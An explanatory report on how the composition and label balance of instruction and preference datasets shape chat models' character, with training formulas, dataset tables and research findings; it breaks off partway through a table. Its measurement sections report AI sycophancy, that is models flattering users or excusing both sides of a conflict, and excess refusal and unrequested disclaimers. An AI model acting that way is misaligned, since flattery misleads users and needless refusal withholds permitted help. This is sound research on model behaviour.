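# Preference and instruction datasets: how their composition and label balance shape a model's character

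## How example answers and comparisons train a chat model

A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a language model that developers have trained to answer people. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers then continue with post-training, which uses much smaller datasets built for the purpose. Instruction data pairs prompts with example answers for the model to imitate. Preference data consists of preference pairs, each with one prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Both kinds of data strongly influence whether a model flatters its users, refuses harmless requests or answers a one-line question with five paragraphs.

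*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates preference data with the prompt "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" This prompt is convenient to follow through training because no answer to it is simply correct, and answers differ mostly in manner. One gives a flat verdict, another says it depends, and a third opens by praising the question.

A model that has only been pretrained may not answer a question at all. It might continue with "Is a taco a sandwich? Is a burrito?", since web pages contain many lists of questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives a real example. The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B, asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a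 post-trained model, wrote two sentences about Bush and stopped.

### Imitating example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the training step that uses instruction data. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss (the number that training pushes down) is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives that token at that point. A token at probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.05 adds 3.0, so lowering the loss means making the example answer more probable. Pretraining uses the same loss, but Lambert explains that when training on example answers, developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to produce answers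 and not users' questions.

If an example answer reads "Great question! Yes, it is a filling inside bread," the training loss gives the tokens in the compliment the same weight as those in the verdict. The data doesn't mark which part the writer cared about, and with only one answer per prompt, it doesn't show the model what to avoid.

### Learning from comparisons

Preference data fills that gap. It is also practical, because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern that later work has modified. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors to help turn GPT-3, a pretrained model, into InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. SFT used about 13,000 prompts. For a second dataset of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine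 model answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

Those pairs train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, $r(x, y)$. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for contests between two items:

$$P(y_A \text{ beats } y_B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)} + e^{r(x,y_B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big)$$

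The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the plain answer about the hot dog scores one point higher than the flattering one, the formula gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. A two-point lead gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. If $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ is the rejected one, the reward model's loss on the pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, which falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

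The formula assumes that each answer has one underlying score and that human choices vary around it. They vary considerably. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If half of them like a joke and half do not, a single score can only average their preferences.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the chat model to earn high scores while staying close to where it started:

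$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score over prompts $x$ and over answers $y$ that the model generates. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the one after SFT. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the current model's answers, and it is zero when the probabilities are identical. A larger KL coefficient $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it learned from.

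This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model $\pi^*$ is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its score; $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The effect of a score difference depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose two answers to the hot dog question are equally likely under the reference model, and one scores a point higher. At $\beta = 1$, $\pi^*$ makes the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as likely as the other. At $\beta = 0.5$ the ratio is 7.4, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 22,000. Actual training may not reach these ratios.

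Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless. Rafailov and colleagues got around it by solving the equation for the score, $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and putting that into the Bradley-Terry formula. The $Z(x)$ term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers and cancels. What remains contains no reward model at all, and it gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

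$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The shift $s(y)$ is positive if training has made the answer $y$ more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely. At the start, the shifts for the chosen and rejected answers are both 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss drops to 0.626. The loss depends only on the gap between the two shifts, so it doesn't determine whether either answer becomes more or less likely. DPO also trains on a fixed set of answers, whereas RLHF has the model generate new ones during training.

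Training recipes have grown since InstructGPT. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples for SFT, then preference pairs, then a short stage of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and distilling their skills into one. Developers of the leading chat models do not publish full details, so outsiders cannot tell how much each stage shapes a model's manner.

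### Three choices behind a preference dataset

Movva and colleagues describe a preference dataset as the product of three distributions. In the notation used above, with $\ell$ for the label, they are

$$\Pr(x)\cdot \Pr(y_A, y_B \mid x)\cdot \Pr(\ell \mid x, y_A, y_B)$$

or in words: which prompts, which candidate answers, which labels.

The prompts in a dataset determine which situations it covers. For example, a model can agree or disagree with a user who writes "I've always said a hot dog is a sandwich. Am I right?", but "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" gives it no opinion to agree with. If no prompts include the user's opinion, a model can learn little about agreeing with users from the dataset, whoever labels it.

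Labels can measure a preference only for features that differ between the two answers in a pair. If both answers in every pair call a hot dog a sandwich, no label can favour the opposite view. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found that paired answers were much more alike in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset whose answers come from one family of models, than in UltraFeedback, a dataset with machine-made answers and ratings.

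Labels are added last, by a person, another model, or a simple rule such as "the answer that obeyed the word limit wins". A feature that predicts which answer was labeled "chosen" is an expressed preference. As Lambert points out, "chosen" means only that the answer beat the alternative shown beside it, and both may be wrong.

The difference between the three matters when repairing a dataset. Relabelling can reverse a preference the data already expresses, but creating a preference about something that never varies in the data requires new answers or new prompts.

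### Label balance

Every preference pair has one chosen and one rejected answer, so a dataset always holds equal numbers of each. But a particular feature can appear more often in one group than in the other. A feature's label balance is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the feature, counting only pairs in which exactly one answer has it. A feature is balanced when this share is 50%.

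The ten pairs of answers below are invented, and all respond to the hot dog question. The table records whether each answer opens with praise for the question and whether it commits to a yes or a no.

| Pair | Praise: chosen | Praise: rejected | Verdict: chosen | Verdict: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | yes |
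| 5 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 7 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 8 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 | no | no | yes | yes |

Pairs 9 and 10 do not count towards the label balance for praise, because the two answers in each pair do not differ on it. The answer with praise won six of the other eight pairs, a label balance of 75%. Six pairs differ on verdicts, and the answer with a verdict won three of them, a balance of 50%. Verdicts are more common than praise, appearing in 14 of the 20 answers against 10, yet have a lower balance, so a feature's frequency does not determine its label balance. If all twenty answers are in English, "is in English" has no label balance, and the dataset provides no evidence about whether English answers are preferred.

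Six out of eight is weak evidence, because a fair coin comes up heads at least six times in eight about 14% of the time. A 75% balance over thousands of pairs would not be due to chance, and training on those pairs tends to make the model consistently favor the kind of answer that was preferred more often.

A tilt toward a feature in the labels does not show that annotators wanted that feature. Answers containing praise, for example, may have won because they were also longer. Movva and colleagues therefore estimate each feature's effect while holding the difference in word count fixed. They also note that a model can learn a feature that correlates with the label even if the feature did not cause anyone's choice.

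Careless labelling has a different effect from a consistent tilt in the labels. Flipping 30% of the labels at random shrinks a 75% majority to about 60%, which is still a majority. This may be why Shen and colleagues, who flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets, found that the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. As the noise increased, the models' predictions became less confident, moving towards 50% without reversing.

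### Traits, character and how to measure them

A trait is a tendency that a model shows across many prompts, such as flattery or readiness to refuse, and a model's character is the set of its traits. Opening with "Great question!" counts as a trait if the model does it on half of a thousand unrelated prompts, but not if it does it once. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) quotes psychology's classic definition of personality as an enduring internal characteristic "inferred from a pattern of behaviors". Only the pattern of behaviour matters here, so calling a model warm or timid describes its output and implies nothing about inner experience.

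Some researchers use "character" more narrowly than this report does. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's manner from the content of its answers. When asked where to buy steroids, the paper's sarcastic, caring and poetic models all decline, each in its own style. This report counts refusal as a trait too, because whether a model declines also depends on its training data.

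The most direct way to measure a trait is to count how often it appears in a model's responses to a fixed set of test prompts. For sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, the result depends on the prompts and the route of access as well as the model. In one test from *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) presented 1,000 personal conflicts twice, once from each side, and counted how often a model cleared both tellers of blame. DeepSeek's model did so in 82.3% of cases through the developers' programming interface, but in 43% through the consumer chat page. Across the four products they tested, however, sycophancy was more often higher on the consumer page. Most published studies use only the developers' interface. A benchmark that counts open agreement with factual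 claims and another that counts subtler ways of sparing the user's feelings ranked the same models in opposite orders.

Open-ended answers need a judge, which is often another language model with written scoring instructions because human raters are expensive. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 151 people and three model judges rate answers from the same 25 models. The people's and judges' ratings correlated at .51 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, so the judges' ratings contain some real information. But the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at .87, compared with .44 for people, who were evidently responding to more than length.

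Maiya and colleagues use a judge less directly. They offer a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tell it to adopt one without saying which. A judge then infers the choice from the model's answer. They use about 25,000 such trials to rank about 150 traits. This avoids asking the model to describe itself, but the trait it picks when offered a choice may not match how it behaves unprompted. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the chosen answers in their training data, so any quirk in how it interprets "supportive" could affect both the training data and the ranking.

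Questionnaires are the easiest method to run and the weakest. Contreras wrote 300 items about things chat models do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and gave each item to every model 30 times. The answers were highly consistent, but their correlation with people's ratings of the same models' behaviour was only .09. Llama 4 Maverick's answers described it as slightly less guarded than average, while human raters judged it much more guarded than average. Post-training may also teach models to describe themselves consistently.

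Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found conditions under which questionnaires predict behaviour better. When they asked 11 models about one specific behaviour and then tested it in the same conversation, the models' stated intentions correlated with sycophancy at .47. Scores on the Big Five, the standard inventory of human personality, predicted almost nothing. When the questions and the test took place in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy collapsed. The most likely explanation is that the model's earlier answers, which were still in its context, influenced its later ones. If so, a questionnaire run on its own is a poor measure of how much a model will flatter.

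## How the main datasets are made and what they contain

Instruction and preference datasets are made in much the same way. Developers collect prompts, obtain answers, label them if the data is for comparison, filter out what they don't want and mix the rest in some proportion. Outsiders can follow the whole process for only a few models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, makes some of the best documented of these, and released its data along with *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025). The Olmo 3 datasets are called Dolci.

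### Sources of instruction data

People wrote the first influential example answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors answered prompts they had written themselves and prompts from customers. In March 2023, a Stanford group produced examples for its model Alpaca much more cheaply by giving an OpenAI model 175 human-written tasks as seeds. The model generated 52,000 examples for under $500. Two months later, researchers at Meta introduced LIMA, a dataset of only 1,000 examples. Most came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote many of the others. In their own answers, the researchers kept a uniform tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it, so a model that imitates those answers well will do the same.

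Logs of real conversations are the other main source of prompts. WildChat, a widely used collection, holds about a million conversations between ChatGPT and people who agreed to share them. Olmo 3's developers replaced the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers in their WildChat examples with new ones from GPT-4.1. Olmo 3's training data could therefore pair a real person's question with an answer written in the manner OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to use.

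Developers also have models write prompts for skills that the logs barely cover. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the Tülu 3 approach as combining selected existing datasets with synthetic data from the PersonaHub method. This method varies the prompts by giving the model a different invented persona each time.

Current mixtures combine all of these. Grouping the sources that *Olmo 3* lists for its Instruct model, the version without long reasoning, gives these shares:

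| Kind of prompt | Instruction data (2.15 million) | Preference data (260,000) |
|---|---|---|
| General chat (WildChat, OpenAssistant) | 14% | 12% |
| Instructions with exact constraints | 6% | 16% |
| Mathematics | 13% | 10% |
| Coding | 15% | 16% |
| Science | 5% | 13% |
| Safety | 5% | 10% |
| Logic puzzles and checkable reasoning | 22% | none |
| Tool use | 11% | none |
| Languages other than English | 5% | 3% |
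| Other | 4% | 19% |

Mathematics, code, puzzles and tool use make up 60% of the instruction data. The hot dog question would belong to the first row, which contains about one in seven examples. The other rows may also affect the model's manner, since even a worked algebra problem has a tone and a length.

### Filtering and mixing

Some filters directly affect a model's character. The Olmo 3 team removed examples that mentioned other model developers, contained excessive repetition or reflected Chinese political values in their reasoning. They also reduced the number of bare greetings and requests for images, which Olmo 3 cannot make, and judged by manual inspection that the model behaved better afterwards.

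User logs need this kind of attention because they reflect whoever happened to be chatting. In a set of 57,819 chat prompts for the later reinforcement-learning stage, the team found 1,284 appearances of Natsuki, 1,243 of Monika and 1,076 of Sayori, all characters in the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*. The team capped each character at ten. Citing its experience of reading WildChat prompts, it also limited WildChat to 35% of the preference prompts.

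The team chose its data mixtures mostly by trial and error. For the instruction data, it trained one model on a base set of 100,000 examples and others on that set plus up to 100,000 examples of one kind. Adding WildChat raised the score on AlpacaEval, which uses a model to compare chat answers, from 5.8 to 19.2. Adding safety data lowered a coding score from 23.2 to 14.0. For the preference data, the team found that more coding prompts surprisingly lowered coding scores. It compared nine hand-designed mixtures with a near-uniform sample and kept the best.

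The team based these choices on benchmarks of skill, safety and general chat quality, followed by what it calls "vibe tests", in which team members read the model's answers to a set of questions. The benchmarks included no separate measure of flattery or warmth, so much of the model's character is probably a by-product of choices the developers made for other reasons.

### How the answers in a pair come to differ

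A preference dataset's prompts limit what it can teach. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used a language model to sort the prompts of four general preference datasets into twelve categories. Requests for information made up 38% to 51% of the prompts in each dataset, and requests for advice only 3% to 7%. Flattery and warmth probably matter most in requests for advice.

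Dataset builders also choose where the answers come from. HH-RLHF uses a single family of models, while UltraFeedback uses 17 models and includes four answers to each prompt. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 follow UltraFeedback's design with newer models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* adds answers sampled from early versions of the model being trained, so some of the labels concern that model's own habits.

Sampling responses from many models produces large differences between them, but the responses usually differ in several ways at once. A stronger model is more often right and also tends to write more, so a single label can't show whether a response was preferred for its correctness or its length.

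A pool of models can also be too uniform in quality. When the Olmo 3 team updated the OLMo 2 method with a better judge and better models, models trained on the new data averaged 55.4 on nine benchmarks, against 55.5 with the old data. The team suspected that nearly all the answers were now good, which left little contrast between the chosen and rejected ones. Making sure that weak models contributed to every set of answers raised the average to 56.3. Always using the worst answer as the rejected one raised it to 57.4.

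Half of the final Olmo 3 preference data is made without a judge. For each prompt, the chosen answer comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. This method is called delta learning, after the gap in quality between the answers. Training on these pairs alone gave a score of 57.6, and training on them together with the judged pairs gave 60.4. But every consistent difference between the two Qwen models becomes a preference in the data, including differences nobody would have asked for. Suppose the large model praised the user's question in 30% of its answers and the small one in 10%, independently of each other. Then 27% of pairs would have praise only in the chosen answer and 7% only in the rejected one, which is a label balance of 79%.

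Preference data built from a single fixed pair of models may also improve a model less. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), training a small Qwen model on an OLMo 2 preference mixture raised its average over seven benchmarks by 3.2 points. Training it on datasets that each used one fixed pair raised the average by 0.55 points, averaged over five such datasets. These benchmarks again measure skill, so they don't show which method gives a model a better manner.

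Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, takes almost the opposite approach by prompting one model to write four answers that reflect diverse values. Its builders chose this method after finding that the answers of 21 leading models varied less than people's preferences did. Answers from the same model differ less in skill, so the labels give more information about which outlooks and styles people prefer. However, the answers vary mainly in the ways the prompt encourages, and some may be unlike anything the model would produce without that prompt.

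One could instead edit a single answer so that only one feature changes, but this is hard to do. In Code-Preference-Pairs, the rejected program is the chosen one with bugs inserted. But the chosen program also has explanatory comments, and Djuhera and colleagues found pairs that differed only in their comments. A model could learn from these pairs to comment its code more, whether or not it learned to avoid bugs.

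Filters can create preferences too. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the team removed chosen answers in which a model identified itself as another developer's product but kept such rejected answers, reasoning that bad rejected answers make a useful contrast. If the filter caught every case, "claims to be Qwen" would have a label balance of 0%. The team would surely want that, but filtering only the chosen answers for a less obvious feature would tilt the labels just as strongly. Another filter counters a tilt toward longer answers. In a fifth of the judged pairs, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one, so for chat and multi-turn prompts the team kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens.

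### Who labels, and what they are asked

Research on preferences also often uses HelpSteer3 from Nvidia, PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University, and PRISM, an academic project that recruited people born in 75 countries. Other studies use data from LMArena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models.

| Dataset | Size | Prompts | Answers | Labeller | Instruction or rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
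| HH-RLHF | About 169,000 pairs | Crowdworkers' own conversations | Anthropic models | The same crowdworkers | Pick the more helpful and honest answer; in attempts to provoke harm, pick the more harmful one, which becomes "rejected" |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts, four answers each | Public instruction datasets | 17 models | GPT-4 | Score instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness |
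| HelpSteer3 | Over 40,000 pairs | Mostly user logs | Many open models | People, with specialists for code, science and languages | Say which answer is more helpful, by how much, and why |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | About 83,000 pairs | Questions likely to draw harmful answers | Small Llama-based models | People and a model together | Choose once for helpfulness and separately for safety |
| PRISM | About 8,000 conversations, 68,000 scored answers | 1,500 participants, some steered towards values or controversy | 21 models | The same participants | Score each answer from "terrible" to "perfect" |
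| LMArena | Releases of up to about 140,000 votes | Website visitors | Two anonymous models | The same visitors | Vote for one, a tie or "both bad"; no further guidance |
| Community Alignment | About 200,000 comparisons | Mostly the labellers | One model, four diverse answers | About 3,200 people in five countries | Choose the answer they prefer |
| Tülu 3 | 272,898 pairs | Existing datasets, user logs and synthetic prompts | Many models, including Tülu's own | Mainly GPT-4o | Score as in UltraFeedback |
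| Olmo 3 Instruct | 259,922 pairs | As in the earlier table | 125,000 pairs from a pool of 23 models; most others from two Qwen models | GPT-4.1 for the 125,000; no judge for the rest | Reject the worst-scoring answer; otherwise, the stronger model's answer wins |

"Chosen" means very different things in these rows. Anthropic deliberately let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. An LMArena vote may reflect a careful check of the facts or a liking for the layout. In PKU-SafeRLHF, clear instructions for making something dangerous can be labelled more helpful but less safe than the other response, so training on only the helpfulness label produces a different model from training on only the safety label. When the Qwen3 32B response is marked as chosen, the label doesn't reflect any comparison of the two responses.

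Human labels are expensive and vary from person to person. They can also show where groups disagree, which is the purpose of PRISM and Community Alignment. A model judge is cheap and applies the same instructions to every example, but any bias it has shifts labels across the whole dataset in the same direction. Because consistent errors create a preference, while random errors mostly weaken one, a slightly biased judge may affect a model's character more than careless human annotators would.

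To turn UltraFeedback's scores into preference pairs, developers average the four scores for each answer and prefer the one with the higher average. A warm but slightly wrong answer might score higher on helpfulness and a dry, correct one higher on truthfulness, in which case the average decides between them. GPT-4 also often gave both answers in a pair the same score, and Djuhera and colleagues note that the choice between them is then arbitrary.

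### Measuring a preference dataset

Shen and colleagues proposed three measurements that work on any set of pairs: how much a reward model gains from more data, how well it withstands flipped labels, and how different the paired answers are. They applied these to HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and an early LMArena release, using reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

A dataset's size mattered less than how well it suited the task. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, reward models gained most from extra data when trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, where each doubling added 2.4% to 4.7%. On RewardBench, a separate benchmark, more data often didn't improve performance and sometimes hurt it. UltraFeedback was the best training set for chat at every size tested, and PKU-SafeRLHF was the best for safety. The researchers suggest that anyone who releases a preference dataset should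 report how much training on all of it improves results over training on 10% to 25% of it.

Flipping labels had little effect on accuracy. But as flips increased, reward models trained on HH-RLHF and the LMArena data drifted towards 50% confidence faster than the others, and the authors suggest that HH-RLHF's labels may have been noisier to begin with. For the third measurement, they compared training on dissimilar pairs with training on a random sample of the same size. The dissimilar pairs often helped the smallest model but made little difference to those with a billion parameters or more.

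A developer can use these figures to decide how much data to buy and from where, but they don't show which features the labels favour. Two datasets could match on all three measurements even if the labels favour bluntness in one and tact in the other.

### When a second judge disagrees

Djuhera and colleagues checked the recorded choices in five datasets (the Tülu 3 mixture, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, Code-Preference-Pairs and a collection called ORPO) by scoring both answers in every pair with FsfairX, an existing reward model. In all but the code dataset, FsfairX scored the chosen answer higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. They call the remaining pairs misaligned and say that such pairs degrade performance.

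Their best evidence comes from training a Llama and a Qwen model on each dataset with and without those pairs. Removing the pairs raised the average over 14 benchmarks in all ten comparisons, by between 0.5 and 1.5 points. Having less data doesn't alone explain the gain. On HelpSteer3, dropping the pairs that FsfairX disagreed with improved results slightly, while keeping only pairs with a large gap in score made them worse. However, a mixture drawn from the five datasets with this filter alone scored below the unfiltered Tülu 3 data on both models. Their final mixture beat Tülu 3 with 30% fewer pairs, but they had also selected those pairs for prompt quality and type of task.

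A reward model can disagree with a quarter of the labels even when fewer than a quarter are wrong. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, and that the label and the reward model each identify it 85% of the time, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 74.5\%$ of pairs. In half of the disagreements, the reward model is wrong. FsfairX disagreed with these datasets about as often as InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another.

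FsfairX is also less independent than the paper implies. Its training data included UltraFeedback, which is one of the five datasets and part of the Tülu 3 mixture, so its agreement with both may be inflated. A second reward model, Skywork, gave broadly similar score differences on Tülu 3 and ORPO, so those differences are less likely to be peculiar to FsfairX.

HelpSteer2's human annotators scored individual answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The authors then averaged those scores to make the preference pairs, so a long, complicated answer could beat a more helpful one without any annotator having preferred it. In this dataset, disagreement with FsfairX may therefore reflect the averaging more than the annotators' judgments.

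The idea of a wrong label applies least well to character. Someone who prefers a program that fails because of a bug has made a mistake, but two people who disagree about a joke in the answer about hot dogs have not. Filtering by a single reward model therefore replaces a mixture of tastes with that model's scoring. Suppose that in 100 pairs only one answer contains praise, and that the answer with praise won 50 of them. A reward model that scores praise highly might agree with 45 of those wins but only 25 of the 50 losses. Dropping the disagreements leaves 70 pairs, and the answer with praise wins 64% of them. The study's benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and following instructions, so they would probably not detect the change.

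### What the leading companies disclose

Outsiders can't check any of this for the most widely used models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, describes the training data in a few lines as public internet data, material from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, is slightly more specific and mentions labelling services, paid contractors and users who opted in. Neither card gives the number of preference pairs, the mix of prompts or the instructions to labellers. Shen and colleagues had already complained in 2024 that technical reports stress the quality of preference data but give few or no details about it.

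The secrecy also affects open datasets. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, GPT-4o judged answers for Tülu 3, and GPT-4.1 judged pairs and wrote example answers for Olmo 3. Researchers can count how often those judges favoured longer answers or answers containing praise, but they can't trace these preferences to the judges' training data.

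## What annotators reward in each dataset

Most studies of preference data start from a feature that the researchers already suspect affects the labels, such as praise, so they miss features nobody suspected. Movva and colleagues tried to find the features from the data itself. They applied one method to LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tülu 3 mixture and a collection of Reddit comments. In the Reddit data, people wrote both answers, and the chosen comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. The team removed text in languages other than English and questions with one correct answer, such as mathematics problems, which left mostly conversations where the manner of the answer matters.

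### Finding features without naming them first

The method starts with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (1,536 of them here) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's captures how the two differ, but a person can't read the result. The team therefore trained a separate sparse autoencoder on these differences for each dataset. This is a small network that learns to rebuild each difference from a limited set of features. Each autoencoder had 32 features, and on average only four could be active for any one pair. Because of this limit, a feature tends to represent a contrast that recurs across many pairs, such as list formatting versus paragraphs. Its value is positive if the first answer has more of the quality, negative if the second does, and zero if the pair does not differ on it.

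To name each feature, GPT-5 read five pairs with high values of that feature and described what set the answers apart. It did this five times with different examples. GPT-5 mini then judged 300 fresh pairs using only each description. The team kept the description whose judgments best matched the feature's actual values, and dropped the feature if even that match could have been due to chance. On average, about 20 of the 32 features remained.

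Up to this point the method has not used a single label. The surviving features show what a dataset can measure. To find out what annotators expressed, the team fitted a logistic regression for each feature $j$:

$$\Pr(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in word count between the answers, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Including $\ell$ makes $\beta_j$ measure the feature's association with the label at a given difference in length. The team reports the result as a change in win rate, which is the difference between how often an answer wins when it has more of the feature than its rival and how often it wins when it has less.

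The change in win rate can be converted into label balance. If answers with the feature win a share $b$ of the pairs that differ on it, answers without it win $1-b$, so the change in win rate is $b-(1-b) = 2b-1$. After the adjustment for length, a change of +19 points therefore means a label balance of about 60%, and −31 points means about 35%. Praise in the table of hot dog answers has a 75% balance, which would be a change of +50 points before any adjustment.

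The team tested how well a short list of named features predicted the labels, because such a list could easily miss most of what drives them. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a prediction ranks a random pair won by the first answer above a random pair won by the second. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Averaged over five datasets, the features scored 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model that the team trained on the full text. That is about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but the share varies widely between datasets. On LMArena the features scored 0.700 against 0.716, which is nearly all of the improvement. On HH-RLHF they scored only 0.587 against 0.789.

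HH-RLHF is probably harder because the right answer depends heavily on the request, and the features describe only the answers. Refusing is good when someone asks how to hurt a neighbour but bad when someone asks for a recipe. With the full embeddings, giving the predictor information about how prompt and answer interact raised its score on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports a similar result for ten language models trained as reward models on the same dataset. None reached 0.74 from text alone, but adding four explicit measurements (length, toxicity, signs of refusal, and similarity between prompt and answer) raised the best score to 0.84. Each measurement had only a weak effect by itself, and the gain seems to depend on their combinations.

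Community Alignment allows a different check because many of its annotators wrote down why they chose an answer. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 of these explanations, which the method had never used, and had a model compare each one with the four features active for that pair of answers. At least one feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% when four features were picked at random from the inactive ones. People don't reliably report their own reasons, so this is supporting evidence at best.

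### What the answers allow a dataset to measure

PRISM and Community Alignment both asked participants to start conversations about their values, but the features found in the two datasets are quite different. In PRISM, answers to questions about abortion or religion differ mainly in whether the model engages and in what tone. In Community Alignment, the answers differ in substance, such as whether they give practical steps or advice about mindset, are optimistic or critical, or suggest luxury or budget options. Movva and colleagues attribute this to how the answers were generated. PRISM drew them independently from 21 models, some of which refuse much more readily than others, while Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values.

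This comparison is observational, since the two projects also differ in their participants and prompts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Community Alignment, reports a controlled version. The researchers gave each of PRISM's opening prompts three sets of candidate answers: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and four answers that one Llama model wrote together when told to represent diverse values. A GPT-4o judge then relabelled all three sets by the same rule, favouring one pole of a value, for instance traditional over secular, so that only the answers differed between sets.

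Fine-tuning on either of the first two sets had little measured effect, with the judge preferring the fine-tuned models' answers to the original model's about half the time. Fine-tuning on the third set raised that to between 70% and 90%. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, which may have inflated the scores, but it did so for all three sets. These were chat models, so the result applies beyond reward models. Consistent labelling could not teach them a value that the answers in the data hardly ever expressed.

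The answers were rarely traditional because models tend to respond alike. For 60 everyday prompts, independent sampling produced at least one traditional answer among four candidates only 15% of the time. Asking for diverse answers raised this to 60%.

### What annotators favoured

The table gives some of the largest effects in each dataset, in points of win rate with length held constant.

| Dataset | Favoured | Disfavoured |
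|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing (−31); cautious, noncommittal framing (−21); avoiding sexual description (−14) |
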